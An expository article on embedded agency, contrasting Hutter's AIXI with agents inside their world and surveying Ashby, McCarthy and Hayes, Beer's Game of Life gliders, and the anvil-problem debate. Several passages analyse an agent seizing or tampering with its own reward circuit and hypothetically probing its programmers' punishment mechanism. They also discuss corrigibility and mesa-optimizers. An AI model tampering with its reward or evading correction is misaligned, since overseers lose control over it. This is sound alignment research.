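# Embedded Agency and Earlier Academic Models of Agents Inside Their Environment

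## The standard agent model and what embedded agency objects to

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program. Most formal theories of rational choice place the agent outside its world, connected to it only by one channel for incoming information and another for outgoing actions. Real agents are not separated from the world in this way. A robot's computer, for example, draws power from the building it works in and obeys the same physics as everything around it, and someone can unplug it, copy it or rewrite its code.

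*Embedded Agency*, a 2018 text by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, named the subject and listed open problems in it. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI alignment. Many of these problems have an older history in cybernetics, game theory and philosophy, and in the mathematical theory of ideal agents that Marcus Hutter began in 2000. Demski and Garrabrant contrast embedded agents with the agents in Hutter's theory, so their objections are hard to follow without knowing that theory.

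### The loop, the prior and the equation

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes both with conditional probabilities. The agent is a policy π, where π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. The environment is μ, where μ(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a. The paper's example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every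 time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

Reinforcement learning uses the same loop, as does control theory under different names. Hutter added an answer for the case where the agent does not know μ. In that case, the agent needs a hypothesis class (a set of environments it considers possible) and a prior weight for each environment.

Ray Solomonoff had proposed such weights in 1964, for an observer who only predicts. His hypotheses are all the computable ones, and shorter programs get more weight. The measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x and a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program,

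$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long random string has high complexity. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K the weight $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves it. Legg and Hutter give a homely case: after 2, 4, 6, 8 most people expect 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The polynomial takes longer to write down.

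The prior probability of x can also be seen as the chance that U's output begins with x when U runs a program made of coin flips. Some programs stop printing after x, so the probabilities of the strings xa, which extend x by one symbol a, can add up to less than the probability of x. A function ν that satisfies $\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa)$ is a semimeasure.

The prior is attractive because, if it gives positive weight to the true source of the data, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives this guarantee from a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. The requirement that the true source have positive weight is called realizability, and much of the trouble with embedded agents arises because this condition fails.

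AIXI is Hutter's agent, the result of joining Solomonoff's prior to planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that output exactly the given percepts when given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. A program that gets any past percept wrong is permanently excluded, and AIXI learns only through this exclusion. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) describes this inner sum as a generalisation of Solomonoff's distribution that includes actions. The bracket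 holds the total reward from the current cycle k to the last cycle m. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. Each sum averages over the possible next percepts, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts received by then. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

As a toy example, suppose the agent lives for two cycles, has two buttons that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and could be in one of only two environments. In environment A, which takes 1 bit to describe, the left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the right button with probability 0.1. In environment B, which takes 3 bits, these probabilities are reversed. The weights of A and B are 1/2 and 1/8, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to sum to 1.

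- In cycle one, left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and right has 0.26. Both buttons are equally informative about which environment is real, so there is no reason to experiment with the worse one. The agent presses left and gets 0.
- Now the update. A zero from the left button had probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, so the new weights stand in the ratio 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 4 to 9. Environment A falls from 0.80 to about 0.31 and B rises to about 0.69.
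- In cycle two, left has an expected reward of about 0.35 and right about 0.65. The agent presses right.

AIXI does this with every computable environment at once, over a whole lifetime. It is optimal in a precise and limited sense, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) spells out: no agent has a higher expected reward when the universal prior supplies the weights, though in a given environment some other agent may do better. Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence,

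$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, and E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since it does well in one fairly complex environment and nowhere else. AIXI scores highest, which is unsurprising given that the measure descends from the AIXI equation.

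The measure and AIXI have serious faults that would remain even if the agent really did live outside its world. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes two objections to the measure: the score depends on the choice of universal machine, and environments of complexity 100 or less almost entirely determine it, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The choice of machine also matters for AIXI because it determines the prior. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but as Meulemans and colleagues recount, Orseau and then Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior prevents this. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic" prior puts heavy weight on a world that gives no further reward after any departure from some chosen policy. If that policy yields a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns whether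 the prior was right.

### Where the agent stands outside

Every number in the two-button example concerned what the world would do after a press. None concerned whether the press would happen, or whether the device working out 0.65 would still be running in cycle two. The general formula has the same gap. The probability of a history is

$$\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\; \mu(e_i \mid h_{<i}, a_i),$$

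one factor for the agent and one for the environment in every cycle, with $h_{<i}$ for everything that happened before cycle i. The agent is uncertain about μ alone. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent "decoupled": it treats itself and its environment as two separate programs, where an embedded agent would consider a single program that computes both. Demski and Garrabrant's word is "dualistic".

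The formula fixes the channels, so μ can depend on the agent only through the actions it has sent. This rule fails if a neighbour reads the agent's source code and acts on a prediction of what it will do, or if the environment contains a second copy of the agent. It also fails when the agent's processor gives off waste heat, because the heat depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does.

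In the standard model, nothing can overwrite the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's division of mind from body. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The assumption enters the AIXI equation through the later maxima, which presuppose that an agent will be present in every cycle up to m, still maximising by the same rule. This leads to the anvil problem, the worry that such an agent would not recognise that dropping an anvil on its own computer would end it.

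Another objection is that AIXI's hypotheses are programs, but AIXI itself is not one. Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer without ever signalling that they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter, citing later work, say that exact AIXI may be harder still to compute. Either way, AIXI is harder to compute than any world it considers, so none of those worlds contains it or another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when two such agents interact, each one's true environment lies outside its hypothesis class, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

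Approximating AIXI does not remove the difficulty. Hutter reports that a program called MC-AIXI-CTW approximates AIXI well enough to learn tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. The program runs on an ordinary computer and so is part of the physical world, but its model covers only the game.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant present the contrast through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what each button press would do in any given game. He does not need to think about himself, and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. Demski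 and Garrabrant say that AIXI is a good theory of an agent like Alexei.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed actions into. She will take exactly one action, and which one she takes is itself a fact about her world, so it is unclear what it means to pick an action that is "better than the rest". She is smaller than her world and cannot store an exact model of it, let alone a set of rival models to narrow down with Bayes's rule. She can alter herself, perhaps for the worse. Because she is made of parts, some of them may end up pursuing aims of their own.

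Demski and Garrabrant identify four complications for embedded agents. Such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as the environment. They warn against treating these complications as separate. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case its input and output channels are no longer well defined.

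The complications suggested four groups of problems to them. Decision theory, in their use, asks what optimisation is when there is no function from actions to rewards to maximise. Embedded world-models concerns useful models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation starts from an agent that builds a more intelligent successor: the builder has all the power, since it settles what the successor will be, and yet the successor will soon outthink it. Subsystem alignment is the same worry turned inward. An agent out to save the world might set up a sub-agent that cares only about raising money, and the sub-agent might propose plans that raise a great deal of money and wreck the world. In the revised text the four groups contain these problems:

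| Group | Problem | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals | What would follow from action B, if the agent can prove that it will take action A? |
| | Newcomblike problems | How should an agent choose when its world contains copies or reliable predictors of it? |
| | Other agents | How should it reason about agents who are also reasoning about it? |
| | Extortion | When should it give in to a threat, if giving in is what makes threats pay? |
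| | Coordination | How can agents who reason about one another settle on an outcome that suits them all? |
| | Logical updatelessness | How can it act as its earlier self would have wished, if that self had not yet worked out the logical facts? |
| Embedded world-models | Realizability, or grain of truth | What can an agent learn if the true world is missing from its hypothesis class? |
| | Logical uncertainty | What probability should it give to consequences it has not yet deduced? |
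| | High-level models | How can it model the world in terms of tables and chairs? |
| | Multi-level models | How can it move between descriptions of one world at different levels of detail? |
| | Ontological crises | What becomes of a goal when a better model no longer contains the thing the goal was about? |
| | Naturalized induction | How can it learn a model of the world that includes the learner? |
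| | Anthropic reasoning | How should it reason when several copies of it may exist? |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor too clever for it to predict? |
| | Tiling | How can it make sure that its future selves will go on serving its goals? |
| | Goodhart's law | How can it optimise a stand-in for its goal without breaking the link between the two? |
| | Value learning, or value loading | How can a successor learn the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor? |
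| | Corrigibility | How can a successor come to accept correction when its goals give it reason to resist? |
| | Informed oversight | How can a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system? |
| Subsystem alignment | Benign induction | How can an agent search for good predictors without turning up ones that have aims of their own? |
| | Benign optimization | How can it search for good solutions under the same restriction? |
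| | Transparency | How can anyone see what a part of the system is really computing? |
| | Mesa-optimizers | What if a search finds a solution that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective? |

### What kind of answer would count

Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it describes a different kind of agent from Emmy, not because nobody can run it. They describe a disagreement between a theorist and a programmer about an abstract model. The programmer objects that the model is intractable, and the theorist replies that it was never meant to be run, but to help people understand something that also matters in the things they do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They want an account of good reasoning for an agent in Emmy's position that is as solid as the one Bayesian theory gives for Alexei, and they say the answers "don't need to run".

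In an earlier MIRI document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess to argue for this order of work. They recall that in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves. Nobody can build the full tree for chess, but the idea of it makes clear what a practical shortcut is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something similar for an agent "embedded within and computed by a complex universe". They thought Legg and Hutter's measure was the right type of thing, a formal score, but had the wrong content. It assumes that the agent and environment are separate, and it scores agents by the reward they receive, so an agent can score well by seizing control of its own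 reward channel.

Whether AI safety needs any of this is a separate dispute, which Demski and Garrabrant decline to argue in the text. They worry that developers will build powerful systems using concepts of agency that break down for anything located in the world, but they do not predict that future machines will fail by being "bad at counterfactuals". Their afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, sums up this outlook by calling dualism an unrealistic framework for general-purpose AI. They concede in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute search, without understanding any of this. That is a fair point against the strict necessity of the programme, though evolution is a poor example of how to get the goals one intended.

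### Four grades of priority

Demski and Garrabrant call their list "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 agenda, so they don't claim to have discovered most of its items. Who discovered a given problem depends on what counts as discovery. Someone may remark on a problem, pose it, formalise it, or solve it in a special case, and doing one of these does not earn credit for the others.

A 2012 remark by Hutter only mentions the difficulty. He imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked whether it would tamper with its reward, copy itself or improve itself, and how it would deal with another AIXI. He answered "likely yes" or "likely no" to several of these questions and called the area essentially unexplored.

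Citing a 2013 post by Rob Bensinger, Soares and Fallenstein posed the problem of naturalized induction by listing what an answer would have to specify: which environments embed a given agent, what simplicity prior belongs on that set of environments, and how to score the agent.

Formalising requires definitions precise enough to support proofs. Wyeth and Hutter noticed that people usually assumed, without proof, that a version of AIXI with a single universal prior over its actions and percepts jointly would fail. They defined that agent and proved that its predictions can go wrong even in a world that just echoes each action back, if an adversary picks the actions. They leave open whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself.

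Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices that let agents like AIXI predict one another, but they are a solution only for agents with unlimited computing power.

The evidence for this is dates and wording, and both can mislead. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* introduces AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", by which he meant an agent placed in an unfamiliar world and connected to it by two channels. Despite the word "embedded", that agent resembles Alexei rather than Emmy. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page lists a first release in 2018, a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019 and a substantial update of all versions in August 2020. According to MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter*, the update's additions included new discussions of Newcomblike problems, reflective oracles, logical uncertainty and Goodhart's law. A passage in the current text may therefore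 date from 2020, and so may not show what Demski and Garrabrant thought in 2018. The terminology also changed. The revised text uses "mesa-optimizers", a term Demski and Garrabrant adopted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for what they had previously called "optimization daemons".

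## Agents as parts of a larger system before AIXI

Decades before Hutter formulated AIXI, researchers in cybernetics and artificial intelligence described agents as parts of a system that also contained their surroundings. The agent is already in the world in these models, but it is hard to say which part of the system is the agent and what it means for that part to have a choice.

### Ashby's single system

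W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he set out to explain how a brain could be a machine and still learn. He represented everything by variables that an experimenter can measure. If the variables' present values determine how they will change, they form what he called an "absolute" system. The second edition (1960) uses a clearer name, "state-determined system."

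Ashby argues that a free-living organism and its environment together form such a system. In one of his examples, a cyclist pulls the right hand back, the front wheel turns, and the points where the wheels touch the road move to the right. The rider begins to fall to the left, the balance organs in the ear respond, and the muscles push the right hand forward again. Predicting any of this requires the angle of the handlebar, the sideways speed of the wheels' contact points, the position of the rider's centre of gravity relative to those points, the rider's lean, and the state of the nerves, muscles and joints. Ashby assigns the first four to the rider's environment, but notes that the lean could be assigned to either the rider or the environment.

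Ashby can be relaxed about this boundary because he defines the environment by function, as the variables that affect the organism and those that the organism's behaviour changes. He grants that anatomy gives a unique and obvious boundary, but he calls the functional one "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". When a mechanic with an artificial arm struggles with an engine, the arm can be counted as part of the man or part of the machinery. The same is true of a sculptor's chisel, and even of the bones in the sculptor's arm. A child has to learn to chew without biting its tongue, so the tongue is part of the environment of the cerebral cortex. Later in the book, Ashby treats one group of neurons as the environment of another. He considers such divisions harmless because he always analyses the whole and divides it only for convenience of description.

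The idea that organism and environment are one whole predates Ashby, who quotes the physiologist Ernest Starling saying so. Ashby made the idea precise enough to test, since an experimenter can check whether a set of variables determines its own future. He also defined an animal's survival as all of its species' "essential variables", such as blood pressure, staying within certain limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury is soon fatal. Death is therefore an event inside Ashby's model, whereas the AIXI equation does not include it.

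### Automata and the meaning of "can"

A state-determined system has only one future from any given state, so it is unclear how a part of it could have options. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) proposed an answer in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that some strategy will reach its goal. Such a program has to compare the things it can do, even though it is a deterministic machine. They started by assuming, among other things, that the physical world "already contains some intelligent machines called people".

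They represent the world as a set of connected automata. Each automaton has a state, and at every tick its next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives from the others. Its outgoing signals depend on its state. To find out what an automaton p can do, they disconnect its output lines and replace them with free inputs. Then p can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines eventually leads to a state where the condition holds, whether or not p would actually have sent those signals.

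Their example has three automata, with states $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and signals $s_1, s_2, s_3$:

$$a_1(t+1) = a_1(t) + s_2(t)$$

$$a_2(t+1) = a_2(t) + s_1(t) + 2s_3(t)$$

All three automata start in state 0. Automaton 1 sends 2 when its state is 0 and sends 1 otherwise. Automaton 2 always sends 1. In state 0, Automaton 3 sends 0 and stays there. In any other state, it sends 1 and counts upwards.

- If nobody interferes, automaton 2 receives a 2 at the first tick and a 1 at every later tick. Its states are 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so it is never in state 1.
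- Automaton 1 can nevertheless put it in state 1. With $s_1$ cut and free, a signal of 1 at the first tick is enough.
- Automaton 3 cannot. Even if its free signal is 0, automaton 1 still sends 2 at the first tick, and the state of automaton 2 never goes down.

A small change to the example shows that the answer can depend on where the cut is made, even when the machine, the starting state and the question stay the same. Suppose the number added to automaton 1's counter comes from a decision unit inside the same machine instead of from automaton 2. The counter and its output wire now act as the machine's arm. As long as the unit sends 1 at every tick, the system runs as before. If the cut is at the output wire, the machine can put automaton 2 in state 1, for the same reason as before. If the cut is between the decision unit and the arm, it cannot, because the counter reads 0 at the first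 tick whatever the unit sends, so the arm sends 2 and the opportunity to put automaton 2 in state 1 is lost.

McCarthy and Hayes make the same point about the human body. If the cut between a man and his environment is at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If the cut is where nerve impulses reach the muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. They then imagine an "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain. With the cut there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. If the cut keeps moving inward, people can eventually do only what they actually do, and the word "can" becomes superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes don't choose a best notion of "can", because people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

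McCarthy and Hayes let a program use this definition because it has not yet computed what it will do, so it may treat every sequence of outputs as possible. This is sensible for a program that does not analyse itself, but less safe for one that can prove facts about its own output. The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasons its way to taking five dollars over ten, arises from such proofs. The same cut also gives McCarthy and Hayes an account of counterfactuals. "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in a system where someone has cut the nerves leading from the speaker's head and supplied the signals for striking.

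All of this depends on how one divides the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a number of people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can argue that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends the heads will stop interacting with one another but not with their bodies. McCarthy and Hayes generalise this by considering how an automaton might be split into two parts that exchange only a few distinct signals. They sketch, but do not work out, a counting argument that few automata allow such a split, so an automaton that allows one is very unlikely to allow a second, essentially different split. They conclude that the usual division into people and things almost certainly has "a unique, objective and usually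 preferred status".

That is too strong, because the argument treats the world as a random draw from all automata of its size. A system of three loosely connected parts can be split in two in three ways, each with little interaction between the two sides. The body is like this, which is why the joints, the nerves and the organ of will were all plausible places to cut. The Martian's argument does count against lumping all the heads together, but it leaves open which of several good cuts marks the edge of the agent.

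### A glider and its surroundings

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, took up the same picture with the mathematics of dynamical systems. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models agent and environment as two coupled systems. If x is the agent's state and y the environment's, coupling means that the rate of change of each depends on both:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, y), \qquad \dot{y} = g(x, y)$$

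An agent and its environment are in general jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. The agent fits its environment if the path of the coupled pair satisfies a given constraint, such as that the agent's energy never runs out. The modeller chooses both the constraint and the division between agent and environment.

Beer then looked for a case in which the limits of survival would come from the thing itself. The study began after AIXI, with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a small pattern that reappears every four ticks, shifted by one cell diagonally. Nothing moves except in the sense that cells switch on and off. (Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring later described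 an agent computed by a cellular automaton too.)

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) draws the glider's boundary using an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They called a living thing "autopoietic", or self-producing, meaning that it is a network of processes that keeps regenerating its own parts. By this standard, Beer counts the off cells next to the glider's on cells as part of the glider and as its boundary, because the on cells make the right transitions only if those neighbors are off. The 24 cells around the glider form its immediate environment.

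These 24 cells can take $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, different patterns. Beer tried every one on each of the glider's two basic forms, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. A pattern is a nondestructive perturbation if a glider is still present at the next tick, and destructive otherwise. Of these patterns, 99.57 per cent destroy the wedge and 99.87 per cent destroy the rocket. The rest fall into six classes according to which glider configuration comes next. Some have no effect, while others turn the glider or reverse its direction of travel. A pattern that only turns a wedge may destroy a rocket, so whether the glider survives depends on its own state as well as its surroundings.

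In an actual run, the surroundings follow the same rule as the glider and react to it. Of the 72,440 patterns that a wedge survives for one tick, only 4,458 let it survive a second tick when the rest of the grid starts empty, and 2,241 let it survive more than ten. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every life that a glider can have in sufficiently small grids. It then locates these lives in the graph of all states of the whole grid, which is Ashby's single system with every variable included.

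The later *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, contrasts limits that a modeller imposes, such as Ashby's, with limits that follow from how a thing holds together. Only things that can fall apart into the material they are made of have limits of the second kind. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, had used the glider to distinguish three kinds of this fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derive the glider's limits from a network of 352 processes and find no fixed list of essential variables. Different cells matter at different transitions, and some of them lie outside the glider.

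Even here, whether a glider survives depends partly on the observer's definition. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of a glider's organisation as its destruction, and they admit that a more lenient rule, which let it re-form at once, would move the line between life and death. Hobbyists have built patterns that redirect gliders, but in every case Beer examined, the device destroys the glider and makes another one several ticks later. Whether this counts as one glider turning or as one dying and another being born depends on the rule for identity, which the physics of the grid does not determine. Gaul has since extended the theory to a broader family of automata, including one in continuous space.

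### Boundaries, frames and channels

Reinforcement learning researchers recently reached a conclusion close to Ashby's. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices that the system itself does not dictate. They start with a definition from the philosophy of biology, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

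They then argue that each of the four is relative. For the boundary, they cite Nan Jiang's example of a learning program built on a neural network. One can treat the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers, and the optimal policy can differ between the two. The source of action depends on which variables one includes in a causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so one needs a further principle to separate real goals from trivial ones. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

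Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They argue convincingly that some choice of frame is always necessary. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is less clear, because they also discuss choosing frames by how well they predict and explain. The first Martian's appeal to close interaction was a principle of that kind. It dates from the same decade as Dennett's early work on the subject and came with a sketch of the mathematics. Abel and colleagues cite neither Ashby nor McCarthy and Hayes.

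Having many possible boundaries is also a different problem from the lack of well-defined channels that Demski and Garrabrant describe for embedded agents. If several boundaries are acceptable, a modeller can pick one and apply the standard model. The standard model fails when something, such as waste heat, crosses the boundary outside the chosen channels. Relabelling the parts helps only if it brings every such influence into a channel.

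McCarthy and Hayes's "can" has this weakness because it lets only the signals on an automaton's output lines vary. They noticed one resulting problem, which is that a person may pick up any object in a room, so the model would need a line from the person to every object. Another problem occurs when two identical automata start in the same state and always receive the same signals, and therefore always send the same signals. Cutting one automaton's outputs does not change the other, so by the definition the first can make the two act differently, although this will never happen.

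The glider is closer to what Demski and Garrabrant have in mind. It has a boundary but no fixed sensors, because the cells that affect its next state vary with its present state and with the transition. Its survival also depends on a second ring of 32 cells that it cannot sense. It affects its neighbours just by being where it is, and has no output separate from its own body.

### Belief from the inside

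None of these models includes a theory of what the agent should believe. Ashby omits one on purpose because he wants to treat what an organism does, not what it feels or thinks. His account of learning does not require any part of the brain to have a hypothesis about the world. Unstable arrangements in the nervous system tend to destroy themselves and stable ones remain, so behaviour improves much as a species does under natural selection.

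McCarthy and Hayes come closer. They recognize that the universe is too large to describe completely, and their planned program works with a limited stock of facts, written as logical sentences. It acts when it can prove that a strategy will succeed. But they give no rule for how strongly to believe something that the facts neither prove nor disprove. Solomonoff's prior provides such a rule for an observer outside the world.

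They also ask, tentatively, when an automaton inside the world has beliefs. Let $B_p(s, w)$ mean that automaton p, when in state s, believes the proposition w. One can propose any such assignment and then test whether the beliefs are consistent and correct, whether new beliefs follow logically from old ones, whether facts about neighbouring automata cause p to believe them, and whether p does what it believes it should. If so, the assignment is reasonable. A single belief is not enough evidence, because it is easy to find an assignment that fits it. An observer who can see the whole system can use these tests to judge what p believes, but they give p no method for weighing two rival accounts of a world that contains it.

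In Maturana and Varela's sense, a glider "knows" a pattern around it if the pattern changes the glider without destroying it. This kind of knowledge cannot be wrong, and Beer could map it only by trying every pattern from outside the grid. He also considers the glider's own perspective, though he still works it out with the whole grid in view. A glider cannot determine which way it faces or whether it is left- or right-handed, so from its perspective the six classes of perturbation reduce to four.

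## Agents that their environment can destroy or rewrite

In the Game of Life, other patterns can destroy a glider, but the glider has no beliefs about what might destroy it. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable course of events, and since 2008 people have argued over whether those include its own destruction.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, started the argument with a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, apparently in March 2008. He wrote that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because some hypothesis would predict a reward for doing so, and that AIXI could not model an outside event changing its own computation. He said the same of AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs below a set length and running time. He added that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent will always have a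 chance to recover whatever it loses.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong later objected that this conflates two problems. The first is that learning is hard where some mistakes are permanent, which reinforcement learning researchers already knew. They call an environment ergodic, roughly, if an agent can recover from anything it does there. According to the commenter, the first AIXI papers mention the difficulty and then assume ergodicity. The second problem is planning for actions that alter the agent itself, which the commenter thought easier, at least for computable agents that can represent themselves. Another reader pointed out that one can still run AIXItl in a world with permanent losses, but its optimality guarantees no longer hold.

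The objection is right that any learner with no experience of cliffs may walk off one. The anvil problem is a special problem for AIXI only if AIXI would still drop the anvil after the kind of warnings that teach a person not to.

In 2014, Rob Bensinger described three symptoms of AIXI's dualism. "Immortalism" is the inability to expect one's own death. "Preference solipsism" means caring only about one's own inputs. Once AIXI found the circuit that registers its reward, it would get more reward by tampering with that circuit than by anything it could achieve in the outside world. The third symptom is that AIXI would not improve itself. It might learn that there is a computer behind its camera, but not that its thinking happens in that computer, so it would not see the value of a faster chip. Unlike the other two, preference solipsism is not a mistake by AIXI's own standards, because seizing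 the reward circuit does maximise reward. It is a problem for the people who wanted the reward to stand for something else.

The case for immortalism rests on program length. Suppose a short program p reproduces everything AIXI has seen through a webcam for a year. A rival program behaves like p until an anvil fills the picture, then halts. The rival needs extra code to recognise the anvil and halt. If that code takes 20 bits, the rival has about a millionth of p's weight. The year's footage can't raise the rival's weight relative to p, because both programs fit all of it.

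Bensinger defended this reasoning in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes adding a third symbol to 0 and 1 that means death, and banning every hypothesis in which any other symbol follows it. Rob answers that a program that prints a symbol AIXI has never seen is still longer than one that continues with 0s and 1s. Xia then points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a good predictor expects 2 and then endless zeros, so a sequence can contain signs of its own end. Rob agrees, but says that the moments before a jump off a cliff don't look like a countdown, and that every run of punishments AIXI remembers has eventually stopped. He asks Xia how strongly someone who keeps getting burned in implausible ways while making toast should believe that the next attempt will end the universe. Rob can also learn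 about his own death by watching other people die, but AIXI can't draw this kind of conclusion about itself because it can model only computable things and is not computable.

The argument from length is weaker than it looks. Solomonoff's prior already includes programs that stop printing, as Bensinger acknowledges in a note. A program needs no halt command to do this, since it can get stuck in a loop. After a year of footage, p may well be a model of the room's physics plus a rule for reading the signals on the camera's cable. If an anvil crushes the machine in that model, the cable goes dead, and p predicts blank pictures and zero reward after that. A program that predicted a continuing view of the laboratory would need an exception to its own physics. Nobody has shown that AIXI's best hypothesis would take this form, but if it did, predicting the end of the data would require no extra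 bits.

An anonymous AIXI specialist, whose comments Bensinger published, saw no real distinction between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with some fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable version of the latter. The specialist similarly said that damage is just another environment that AIXI's hypothesis class already contains, such as one where the command for the left arm moves the right arm after cycle 718. AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but the specialist doubted that people can either.

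Xia's other plan is to train AIXI by having its programmers lower its reward slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob replies that AIXI would then learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Small punishments also might not outweigh a great reward that some hypothesis predicts at the bottom of the cliff. And AIXI would notice that hands move towards a button just before each punishment, and might test what happens when the hands are gone. The specialist was more hopeful and compared the task to bringing up a child. AIXI should be easier to raise than a teenager in one respect, because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward.

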